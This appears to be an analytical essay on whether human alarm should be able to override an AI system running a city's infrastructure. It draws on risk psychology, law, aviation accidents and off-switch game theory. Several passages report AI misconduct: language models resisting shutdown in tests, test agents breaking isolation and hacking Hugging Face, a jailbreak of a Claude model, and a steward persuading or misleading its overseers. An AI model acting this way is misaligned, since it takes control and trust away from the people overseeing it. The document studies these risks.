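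The results from the students who read the plain description are a problem for anyone defending a filter. On the standard theory, they should have paid about ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large, but they paid far less than that. Sunstein reports similar results among people who weren't upset. In one study, people would pay the same average insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. If calm people can't tell such risks apart, people who spend thirty days calming down won't be able to either. Sunstein thinks it helps to show people the figures side by side or to compare them with familiar risks, and a council could do that on the first night.

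It is also unclear how robust the effect of emotion is. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also found that people preferred an emotionally rich prize to a dull one when the chance of winning was small, but not when they were sure to win. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that a large 2018 project found a slight difference in the opposite direction. The project tested prizes, not shocks, so it casts more doubt on the theory than on the shock result. In separate experiments with over 1,900 participants, Alempaki and coauthors primed people with a good or bad experience and found no systematic effect on how much risk they took, although people who felt better took more risks.

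All these experiments used mild feelings and imaginary or minor harms. Probability neglect may be much worse in a city without power, or the danger may make people think harder about the odds.

### Flying, driving and a missile warning

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans avoided flying and some drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in earlier years. He estimated that about 350 more people died than expected, exceeding the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006), he extended the count to a full year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths.

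Researchers disagree about the size and cause of the increase. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving Fatalities after 9/11*, controlled for weather, trends and other influences and estimated higher figures of 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and perhaps 2,300 in all. Su and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, found no clear nationwide effect, but they did find more deaths and more citations for driving on alcohol or drugs in the Northeast. They suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012), in *9/11, Act II*, compared states and found that driving had increased most near New York and in states with many highways, and that deaths had risen where driving had.

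Fear may not account for all of the switch to driving. Sunstein, writing within six months of the attacks, expected the new airport security to cause deaths by making flying slower and more expensive. Some people may have driven to avoid long queues rather than out of fear.

Still, some people probably died because they or someone else feared planes more than cars. Sunstein says that most people were not at significantly greater risk after the attacks than before, but adds in a footnote that this was much less clear at the time. A traveler's fear in September 2001 could therefore have been warranted without being fitting. The fatal mistake was to compare flying with being safe instead of with driving. The engineers in the blacked-out city could make the same mistake if they thought only about what the steward might do next and forgot what switching it off could do to the ventilators.

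Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow when the satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a malfunction, and he was right. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

Petrov was frightened and reasoned well anyway, though people often tell the story as a victory of calm over fear. He told interviewers that at first he had been unable to move, and that he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. But he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and the ground radar had detected nothing. He also had only minutes, since a missile from the United States would have arrived in about half an hour, so a rule that made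 him wait for his fear to fade would have been useless.

His case does support checking an alarm before acting on it, especially when the action could be catastrophic. If his superiors had believed the warning, they might have launched a retaliation that nobody could call back. An engineer who wrongly stops a steward for an hour usually makes a smaller and more reversible mistake.

### The panic thesis

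Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether fear makes governments decide badly. The panic thesis is that in an emergency, frightened citizens demand excessive measures and frightened officials supply them. Stone (2004) defends it in *War Fever* using the history of free speech in wartime. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein blames these measures on probability neglect and the ease with which people recall vivid events. He argues that the cause is also political, because governments often restrict the liberty of a few people instead of everyone, so most of those who demand the restriction don't have to live under it.

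The removal of about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast of the United States during the Second World War fits this description. Most of them were American citizens. A federal commission concluded in *Personal Justice Denied* (1982) that the causes were "race prejudice, war hysteria and a failure of political leadership".

It is less obvious that a delay would have helped. President Roosevelt signed the order on February 19, 1942, ten weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and demands for removal had grown in that time. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which expanded the powers of American law enforcement, about six weeks after September 11. A thirty-day wait would not have delayed either measure.

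The best-known critics of the thesis are two law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. In *Fear and the Regulatory Model of Counterterrorism* (2002), Posner says that frightened people typically misjudge the size of a risk, or act as though they do, and that they catch fear from one another. But in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), he and Vermeule argue that none of this justifies holding governments to stricter rules in an emergency.

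Posner and Vermeule contrast the standard view, that fear interferes with judgment, with the view that it helps people notice a danger they had been ignoring and motivates them to act on it. Lawson's sympathetic 2007 essay, *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times*, quotes the fuller argument from their book *Terror in the Balance*. They first say that fear has benefits as well as harms. Even if it is harmful on balance, they doubt that it influences policy more in emergencies than in normal times. Even if it does, they doubt that courts could correct for it without weakening security too much. Finally, they say that fear needn't push people toward security, since people can also panic about their liberties.

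In a later exchange, Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, list benefits of American emergencies. The Civil War led to the emancipation of the slaves, and the Great Depression led to social security and labor regulation. These examples support fear less than they appear to, because people may not have chosen the reforms out of fear. Posner and Vermeule offer other explanations themselves. They say women entered the workforce in the Second World War because industry needed workers, and soldiers won the vote because nobody could deny it to people who were expected to fight.

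Posner and Vermeule are more persuasive on remedies. They argue that the panic thesis assumes people can set aside their fear while they are still afraid. A panicked legislature would have to choose the restraints it would have chosen when calm. They found little evidence that constitutions or other institutions can make this happen.

Giving the decision to people less exposed to public fear, such as judges who never face election, has drawbacks. According to a passage Lawson quotes, the insulation that protects judges from politics also deprives them of information, especially about new threats. Judges also work best from precedent, which a new kind of emergency may not provide.

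Strict enforcement of the constitution could instead serve as a precommitment, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast. The people would set limits on the government while calm, and the courts would enforce those limits in an emergency. Posner and Vermeule are not convinced, because someone still has to apply the limits during the emergency. If judges do it, their mistakes do more harm than usual, since a security measure they wrongly block might have prevented an attack. Crocker and Hodges (2018), in *Constitutions, Rule Following, and the Crisis of Constraint*, examine the same difficulty as a supposed paradox, that constitutional rules seem to give way just when people most need them.

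An AI steward could remove this difficulty by enforcing the thirty-day rule itself. It would not share the residents' fear, and it could ignore them until the time was up. But it would then enforce the rule just as firmly when the rule was a mistake.

Posner and Vermeule defend fear as part of a case for deferring to the executive, which they think is faster and better informed than the courts. In the city, the engineers are the ones who are frightened, but the steward is faster and better informed. Their view of fear therefore supports letting the engineers act, while their view of expertise supports leaving the steward alone. Cole (2008), in *No Reason to Believe*, gives a reason to resist the second conclusion. He argues that people should doubt that the executive will give enough weight to liberty precisely because they rely on it for security. The same doubt applies to a steward whose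 job is to keep the grid running and who has to judge how much it matters that residents can stop the steward.

### Officials who were not afraid

Mark Tushnet, another legal scholar, thinks both sides misdescribe what happens. In *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004), he agrees with Posner and Vermeule that the evidence for panic is weak. On his account, officials often already wanted the measures they pass in an emergency, but other people's objections had stopped them. An attack weakens those objections. Officials can then use the public's fear to rally support, and they have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

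Posner and Vermeule accept that emergencies make more things politically possible, but reply that politicians also use tricks in normal times, for good purposes as well as bad. This is fair, but it doesn't help the residents decide whether to believe what they are hearing.

If Tushnet is right, a delay addresses the wrong problem, because the people who drafted the measure were never in a temporary state of mind and can spend the thirty days keeping everyone else frightened. A delay helps only if opponents use it to examine the threat. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, proposes that courts withdraw their usual deference when there is reason to think officials have lied about an emergency or grossly exaggerated it. Under that rule, courts would examine what officials say about the danger, and honest officials could still act quickly.

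### Panic about power

Vermeule (2005), in *Libertarian Panics*, develops the last step of the argument he made with Posner. The mechanisms that supposedly produce security panics, such as mental shortcuts and people copying one another, can just as well produce a libertarian panic, in which the public comes to see a justified security measure as an attack on its freedom. He writes that "panicked crowds may run in any direction" (quoted in History News Network, *Libertarian Panics*). He thinks libertarian panics have happened regularly in American history, and that the reaction to the laws passed after September 11 may have been one. He argues that a reform that makes it harder for a government to act on a security panic will make a libertarian panic more harmful.

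Alarm about an AI steward would often be of this second kind, because it is fear of whoever holds power. Vermeule's argument is therefore the best support in this literature for an override filter. But we can't tell how often this kind of panic occurs just from the fact that the same mechanisms could produce either kind.

One of the fears he dismissed also looks more justified in hindsight. Critics of the Patriot Act worried that the government would use section 215 to obtain people's library records. The Cato Institute's *Libertarian Paranoia Strikes Deep* points out that hardly anyone expected the government to use it to secretly collect the phone records of nearly every American, as it did. Cato is a libertarian think tank and so inclined to make this point, but the point is a good one. The critics had the details wrong and, if anything, were not alarmed enough.

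Posner had not changed his mind by 2014, when a second Cato Institute article quotes him warning that "the fear of government is far more serious than the fear of flying". He had argued that fear can draw a government's attention to neglected threats, and citizens could say the same of their fear of government. To tell panic from a fitting response, people have to know what the institution they fear is doing, not just which institution it is, and the government kept what it was doing under section 215 secret for years.

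### People who react too little

Sociologists who study disasters have found much less panic than the public expects. In *Panic* (2002), Lee Clarke reviews about fifty years of research on fires, floods, earthquakes and similar events and concludes that people rarely lose control and tend to help those around them, including strangers. Norris Johnson (1987) reaches a similar conclusion in *Panic at "The Who Concert Stampede"*, a study of a crush that killed eleven people outside a Cincinnati concert. Witness statements showed many people trying to help one another in a crowd too dense to move in, although the press had described a ruthless mob.

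These disaster researchers usually use "panic" to mean wild, selfish flight, not excessive fear that no longer responds to evidence. People can leave a building in an orderly way because of an unreasonable fear, so this research doesn't refute Sunstein. It does count against the idea that frightened residents will turn into a mob.

It has also found that people are often slow to act. *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill and colleagues, 2005) reconstructed the evacuation of the World Trade Center for the federal investigation. About 17,400 people were in the two towers when the first plane struck the north tower. The median survivor on that tower's lower floors took three minutes to start leaving, while the median survivor closer to the impact, where the damage was more obvious, took five. People gathered their belongings, talked to colleagues and tried to find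 out what had happened.

About 87% of the people in the World Trade Center towers on September 11 survived, including more than 99% of those below the floors that the planes hit. A few minutes made no difference to most of them, but mattered a great deal in the south tower. The second plane hit that tower sixteen minutes after the first hit the north tower. In between, an announcement told people in the south tower that their building was safe and that they could return to their offices. By the time the plane hit, over 90% of the tower's survivors had already begun to leave, and about three-quarters of the people who had started above the 78th floor had got below the impact area.

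Nobody in the south tower knew that a second plane was coming. The official assessment was that the fire was in the other tower and there was no reason to hurry. If the people who left anyway had been wrong, they would have lost a few minutes of work, which is far less than what people risked by calmly going back upstairs, since they could have died there.

In 2026 a much simpler emergency went unanswered for longer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt running systems, describes an accident at Davis station, near Boston, on February 27. Shortly before five in the morning, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and the steps caught his clothing and tightened his shirt around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two briefly pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at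 5:21, and the man died ten days later. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about twelve people walked past before somebody called emergency services roughly eighteen minutes after the fall.

No rule made these riders wait, since anyone may press the button and it takes effect at once. The video doesn't make clear whether they failed to see the danger, thought someone else would deal with it, or worried about getting into trouble. If worry about getting into trouble held back even a few of them, a penalty for false alarms would make such cases more common.

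The first accident at Davis station was not typical. Perez cites a study of security footage by Philpot and colleagues, who found that at least one bystander steps in during nine out of ten public conflicts. Other escalator accidents that year ended better. In June, passers-by in neighboring Cambridge pressed the emergency stop and the trapped person was unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). On July 31, a woman's clothing caught in an escalator at Davis station, and a fellow rider pressed the button. The woman hurt her hand, and the transit authority praised the rider, as Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports. Publicity about the first accident may have taught people where the button was. Quick stops may also be common but rarely make the news.

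Perez points out that a needless stop can also injure people, since riders may fall. The law still lets everyone press the button because the danger is easy to recognize and stopping is generally safe. With an AI steward, the danger may be hard to recognize and stopping may be unsafe. But a region that thinks only about restraining hasty people could end up with an override that nobody uses.

### Does waiting improve decisions?

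Elster's argument for delay requires people to decide better once their fear has faded, but Sunstein reports a pattern in which they may decide worse. Purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake, then fall steadily as memories fade. People on flood plains are much less likely to buy flood insurance if there hasn't been a flood recently. Some of the early buyers of earthquake insurance may have overreacted, but those who let their policies lapse had not necessarily learned anything about earthquakes. The danger may have stayed the same and only become harder to picture. Sunstein suspects that airport security was lax before September 2001 for the same reason.

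Fear can also fade because people learn more about a danger. Posner gives the example of the millennium bug, a flaw that many people expected to disable computers at midnight on December 31, 1999. Their fear diminished as they learned that engineers could fix the affected systems and test the repairs by turning the clocks forward. By contrast, he thinks people fear driving less than rarer dangers because they have grown used to it.

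Laws that make people wait before buying a handgun allow a more direct test, because American states adopted and repealed them at different times. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used changes in these laws since 1970 and estimated that a waiting period reduces gun homicides by about 17% and gun suicides by a smaller percentage. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards and colleagues, 2018) studied 1990 to 2013 and found no significant change in homicides. It did find that gun suicides fell by 2% to 5%, with no significant rise in suicides by other means.

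An earlier study by Ludwig and Cook (2000) had less encouraging results. It examined the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed background checks and a wait of up to five business days on states without similar rules. The study found no clear effect on overall homicide or suicide rates, although gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over, mainly in the states where the wait was new.

The evidence on suicide is the best sign that waiting can improve decisions. Total deaths would not fall if people merely postponed the attempt or chose another method. *Where Are They Now?* (Seiden, 1978), a follow-up study of 515 people who were stopped from killing themselves at the Golden Gate Bridge, also suggests that the wish to die often passes. About 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes. It is reasonable to take their later choice to go on living as the better guide to what they wanted.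 As with the doctors in Denver, though, this evidence is about a wish that passes, not a fear of something in the world.

*Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2023) examines the rush to buy guns that began in late 2012, when many Americans expected tighter gun laws. In states that prevented immediate purchase, handgun sales rose less and homicide rates were lower. The extra guns elsewhere led mainly to more domestic violence. If these results hold, the delay prevented harm from hurried purchases, but they show less about whether it improved judgment. Some buyers may have reconsidered, or they may simply have had no gun on the day of a quarrel. The delay also applied to any buyer who had good reason to fear an attack that week, and the homicide studies don't identify which buyers were right to hurry.

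Consumer cooling-off rights provide even less evidence that waiting improves judgment. Since the 1970s, a federal rule has given Americans three business days to cancel many purchases from door-to-door sellers. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), Jeff Sovern surveyed businesses and found that few customers cancel. They may be satisfied with what they bought, may not know about the right, or may never get round to using it. The cancellation rate alone can't show which explanation is right, or whether the customers who do cancel choose wisely.

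Under these rights, a sale takes effect immediately and the customer can undo it later, whereas the charter makes residents wait thirty days before their decision takes effect. A region that copied the consumer rule would let residents stop the steward immediately and decide over the next few days whether to start it again.

In one laboratory experiment, a short delay changed people's decisions without clearly improving them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Grimm and Mengel (2011), in *Let Me Sleep on It*, made some players wait about ten minutes before answering. Most of them then accepted low offers, which players who answered at once nearly always rejected. The players who waited earned more, but they also let unfair proposers keep most of the money. Whether that is better depends on what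 rejection is for. If the anger that fades during the wait is what makes people treat one another fairly, requiring a wait benefits whoever makes the offers.

None of these studies measures the main harm of delaying an override, which is that the steward keeps doing whatever frightened residents while they wait to stop it. Someone waiting for a handgun or a new vacuum cleaner is usually no worse off in the meantime than before she tried to buy it.

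## Would human alarm track the failures of an AI steward?

A ward nurse sees hundreds of patients a year and soon learns which of them got worse. Residents of a region would have only one steward to watch, and if it ran well for ten years, they would have had no practice at recognizing its failures. They would not meet the conditions that Kahneman and Klein set for trusting an intuition.

Engineers who have never seen an AI steward fail might still notice when the pumps it runs behave unusually, just as parents who have never seen sepsis know how their own child normally behaves. But a developer can update a steward overnight, and an update that makes it run the pumps better may look as strange to the engineers as a fault. They could rehearse failures in a simulator, as pilots do, but only failures that somebody had thought of.

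Alarm is also poorly suited to slow harm. Suppose the steward sends one district slightly less water each month, or drafts every budget with slightly less money for training human operators. A change of 1% is too small to frighten anyone. To notice the harm, somebody has to plot the figures over several years, and calm measurement is more useful for this than fear.

Even people who notice a slow harm may have no way to stop it. Perez had two language models code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm and found no stop in about 80% of the 1,213 that he kept. Where someone could in principle have stopped the system, they mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving physical harms or AI agents, and the legal or institutional means, such as the authority to order a stop, in cases of informational, economic and societal harms. These figures don't show how often anyone was alarmed, so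 we can't tell from them whether people failed to notice the harm or noticed it but couldn't stop it.

### Helpful actions that look like attacks

*What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, imagines humans who exist to serve ants, as an analogy for a much larger gap in understanding. Its imagined memoirs describe how this goes under different rules. In one, a fungus is killing the colonies, but the humans may take only actions that ants could recognize. They lead infected ants away from the nest but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on farms, release them beside the colonies and spear them, sometimes too late.

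Conitzer writes about how to instruct a superintelligence, but the memoirs also illustrate two ways alarm could fail. Ants that could feel alarm might well panic at a cloud of antifungal that would have saved them. They might also feel grateful to the humans with spears, because they would see the rescue but could never conceive of an anteater farm.

People are better placed than the ants because they can ask the steward questions, test a reservoir for poison, and understand part of an explanation even when they can't follow all of it. Conitzer suggests that many researchers who propose ways to align superintelligence may have a smaller gap in mind. But the ant example gives us reason to doubt that frightened people will at least err on the side of safety. If the steward's best actions are often its strangest, alarm could be more common when it is doing well.

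People could try to judge the steward by its results instead of its reasoning. Rost discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. On this view, people must be able to assess the authority's record for themselves, even if they don't understand the authority. Rost argues that a large enough gap in ability between people and the authority threatens this assessment too. He also argues that checks that are separate for human institutions, such as accountability and correction, start to fail together because they all rely on the same capacity for oversight. If the council, the auditors and the courts all learn about the steward from its own reports, one misleading report will mislead all three.

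### A steward that can soothe or frighten

A patient's illness doesn't try to talk the nurse out of worrying. A steward could, and several recent experiments suggest that it might succeed.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual had less effect. The models persuaded mostly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

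In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can resist persuasion when being misled costs them money. Participants took a quiz that paid more for correct answers, while a language model or a person paid to persuade them argued for a right or wrong answer. The model was more persuasive than the humans in both cases, raising participants' scores when it argued for right answers and lowering them when it argued for wrong ones.

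*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports the result most relevant to a steward. About 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model was about as effective at raising belief as at lowering it. It became much worse at promoting the theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief.

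A conspiracy theory is often a belief that someone powerful is secretly doing harm, which is close to what an alarmed resident believes about the steward. A steward could use the same persuasive ability to calm the engineers during a real breakdown. It could also frighten the neighboring town about losing its hospital, then cite that fear as a reason to be left running. But none of these experiments measured fear, and the participants were discussing distant matters from home. Someone whose mother is on a ventilator has better evidence than a chatbot's arguments. On the other hand, the models were older and weaker than any plausible steward, so the experiments probably understate what one could do.

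Calm judgment is also vulnerable to this. A thirty-day delay for residents to investigate also gives the steward thirty days to talk to them. If persuasion is the main worry, the steward may have influenced the first hour of alarm less than any other part of the process.

### What people can see for themselves

The best reason to expect human alarm to be useful is that it can start from effects on people's own lives, without relying on the steward's account of itself. For example, residents can tell that their taps are dry without reading a log.

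In July 2026 people caught AI agents misbehaving. Perez recounts that OpenAI was testing some 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents found a way to communicate and broke out onto the internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The defenders were security staff with AI agents of their own, not frightened members of the public, but they did not need to understand the attackers' aims or wait for OpenAI to explain them.

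An independent source of warning can be worth having even if it is unreliable. Suppose the official monitors miss 10% of the steward's serious failures, and residents fail to become alarmed at 60% of them. If the two groups miss failures independently, only 6% will go unnoticed by both. If residents rely on the same reports as the monitors, their alarm may add nothing, and the share missed by both could stay at 10%. This calculation leaves out the harm from false alarms, which may be substantial.

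Independence is also easy to lose, because a steward that runs the phone network could control what one district hears about a blackout in another. People can tell from the effects that something is wrong, but not what it is. Taps could be dry because the steward has failed or because it is keeping poison out of the pipes.

### Two kinds of cockpit

Pilots have had to make this kind of decision in seconds. On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a new automatic system, MCAS, which pushed the nose down when it calculated that the plane was climbing too steeply. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and the one in use was faulty. The captain pulled the nose back up more than twenty times, and each time MCAS pushed it down again. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew did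 not know what was pushing the nose down.

The pilots had no explanation, but they could see and feel that the plane was diving when it shouldn't. Their alarm was fitting, and the machine was wrong. Their corrections interrupted MCAS for only a few seconds at a time, but a pair of switches would have cut it off. The day before, on the same aircraft with the same fault, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had helped the crew find those switches, and the plane had landed safely. He helped within minutes, though a defender of calm could point out that he was not the one wrestling with the controls. The crew's written report left out some of the most important facts, including their use of the switches, so the next crew took off without that warning.

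On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in a similar way, killing 157. China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration said on March 12 that it had found no basis for a grounding, then ordered one on March 13. After the first crash, its officials had calmly analyzed the risk and estimated that the model could suffer about fifteen more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed MCAS, yet they let it keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Regulators who grounded the model after two similar crashes, before investigators had established the cause, did better.

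The second case points the other way. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen, in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich, working alone with some of his equipment down for maintenance, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the jet's automatic collision-avoidance system issued a command to climb. The copilot pointed this out, but the controller repeated his order more urgently, and the crew kept descending. The cargo pilots were also descending, as their own system had directed. The planes collided, killing all 71 people on board.

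The controller was right that there was danger and right to hurry. His order was wrong because he did not know that the two planes' warning systems had already coordinated their instructions. Each instruction depended on the other crew following theirs, so overriding one of them caused a collision. Aviation authorities have since made it clear that pilots must follow the automatic warning over a controller's contrary order. This rule gives a human's urgent demand less weight than a machine's instruction, and hardly anyone objects to it.

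The two cases differ in who had the better information. The Lion Air pilots had evidence that MCAS was wrong, whereas the controller at Überlingen had older and less complete information than the machines. The collision-avoidance system also does one narrow job that engineers can test thoroughly. A steward would do thousands of jobs, some resembling the MCAS case and others the Überlingen case, and residents might not know which kind they faced. The controller's mistake is the more worrying one if several stewards coordinate, because a region that stopped its own steward could disrupt plans its neighbors relied on.

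### The off-switch game

Another approach to the problem is to ask what the steward itself would gain from letting people stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this with a simple game between a human and a robot that aims only at what the human values but is unsure what that is. It goes as follows:

1. The robot is considering an action. Its value to the human is *U*, which may be positive or negative, and the robot knows only how likely the different values are.
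2. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait.
3. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead, which is worth *U*, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose a steward is considering cutting off a city. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the cut is worth +10 to the residents and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it waits for a human who always judges correctly, only the good cuts go ahead, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The steward therefore gains 4 on average by leaving the switch alone.

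If the human is perfectly rational, the robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad, because her decision gives it information about what she values. The gain from waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the steward were 95% sure that the cut was good, acting would be worth 9 and waiting 9.5, a gain of only 0.5.

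The gain also shrinks if the human makes mistakes. Suppose she makes the right decision with probability *p*, whichever kind of cut it is. For the steward that is 60% sure, waiting is then worth 10*p* − 4. If she is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 4, a gain of 2. If she is right 60% of the time, the steward gains nothing by waiting, and if she is right less often than that, it would serve her better by disabling the switch. A steward that is 95% sure should wait only for someone who is right more than 95% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

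They also derive a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*²:

*gain from waiting = σ² × (how strongly the human's choice tracks U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)*

The first part is what the robot gains because the human's choice is not random. The second part is what it would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. "How strongly her choice tracks *U*" means how much more likely she is, on average, to allow an action when its value rises slightly. If this is zero or negative, the robot has nothing to gain by waiting, however uncertain it is.

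A designer can't fix this just by making the robot less sure of itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a tradeoff that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found. A robot that is too certain, and knows that the human is irrational, has less reason to accept being switched off, while one that is too uncertain keeps asking for permission and is of little use.

### When obedience costs value

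*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) extends the question to a robot that receives many orders. It compares a robot that always obeys with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person values, then does whatever would serve those values best. If the person sometimes gives orders against her own interests, the second robot can do better, but only by sometimes disobeying. The worse her orders are, the more it eventually gains from not always obeying, though it learns her values more slowly because her orders are poorer evidence.

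This is a problem for residents who want an override that always works. Every mistaken override causes a loss that a sufficiently wise steward could have spared them, and by requiring the steward to obey, they accept that loss in advance.

But the result assumes that the robot has the right model of what people might value. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some features people cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots whose models included irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did well in the end. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should aim in the long run for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

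They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasts ten orders in their simulation. During that period, it checks how often an estimate of the person's values based only on her first order would have led it to carry out that order. A robot with a good model should nearly always pass this test. If it often fails, the most likely explanation is that she cares about something its model can't represent, and it should go on obeying.

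Suppose a steward measures blackouts only by deaths and economic losses, and gives no weight to people being left in the dark without an explanation. When residents demand an end to a short and harmless blackout, it will see the demand as an error. After enough such demands, it might conclude that residents are irrational and give their demands even less weight, even though the fault is in its own model.

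### If fear carries information

Both papers represent human error as noise. A "noisily rational" person allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where *β* measures how erratic she is. If *β* is 5, she makes the right decision about 88% of the time when the stakes are 10 but only about 55% of the time when they are 1. Her mistakes are therefore mostly careless ones about things that hardly matter. A defender of an override filter believes nearly the reverse, that people panic and judge worst when they think the stakes are highest, and the model can't represent this.

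It also rules out the possibility that fear improves a decision, because *β* stays the same whatever the person feels. If fear makes people notice danger, they may be more accurate when afraid, or they may make different mistakes, and the kind of mistake can matter more than the number.

Suppose that out of 100 planned cuts, 60 would each be worth +10 to the residents and 40 would each be worth −20. A jumpy overseer stops all 40 harmful cuts but also 30 of the good ones. A composed overseer stops only 6 good cuts but lets 20 harmful ones through. Residents do better under the jumpy overseer, with a total of +300 rather than +140, because one harmful cut cancels out two good ones. A steward that decided whom to defer to by counting mistakes would wrongly choose the composed overseer, who makes the right decision 74 times to the jumpy one's 70.

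According to the formula for the gain from waiting, the steward benefits if people press the switch more readily as the action gets worse, and if this effect is strong enough to outweigh what the steward would lose if they overruled it just as often at random. Even frightened engineers can meet this condition if their fear tracks danger closely enough. But if people fear mainly what they can't understand, and the steward's best actions are the hardest to understand, they could press the switch more readily for better actions, and the steward would do better to ignore them. The off-switch game takes human behavior as given, so it can't settle which of these is true.

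Fear can also provide information that a yes or no does not. If residents' errors were random, their objections would be scattered across everything the steward did. If the same kind of action keeps alarming them, something is causing it. The cause might be a shared misunderstanding or a shared value that the steward lacks, and in either case a steward that wanted to serve them would investigate before dismissing their alarm.

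None of this shows that a real steward would be built to care, or would let people switch it off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines arguments that it will be hard to design AI agents that let people shut them down before they cause a catastrophe, and finds that these arguments need substantial further assumptions. In one test he reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told them to allow it, two of the three nearly always did, but the third, Grok 4, still resisted 72% of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once they were told how to comply, or why they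 were being shut down.

Thorstad takes this to show that requests should be clear and come with reasons. That is sensible advice for planned shutdowns, but an engineer who cannot explain their fear can still give a clear order, though not a reason. A steward that complied only with explained requests would itself filter out the kind of alarm that calm assessment is most likely to miss.

Thorstad also limits the duty to shut down to particular circumstances, because stopping when asked isn't always desirable. A steward running a hospital, for example, shouldn't abandon it at a child's request. But someone has to judge whether the circumstances hold, and if that is the steward, an override will work only when the steward already agrees that something may be wrong.

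### Ninety minutes in June 2026

People have come closest to stopping a powerful AI in a hurry in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organizations that defend computer systems. Both were offline by the night of June 12.

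Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a "jailbreak", a way to get around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, June 11. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

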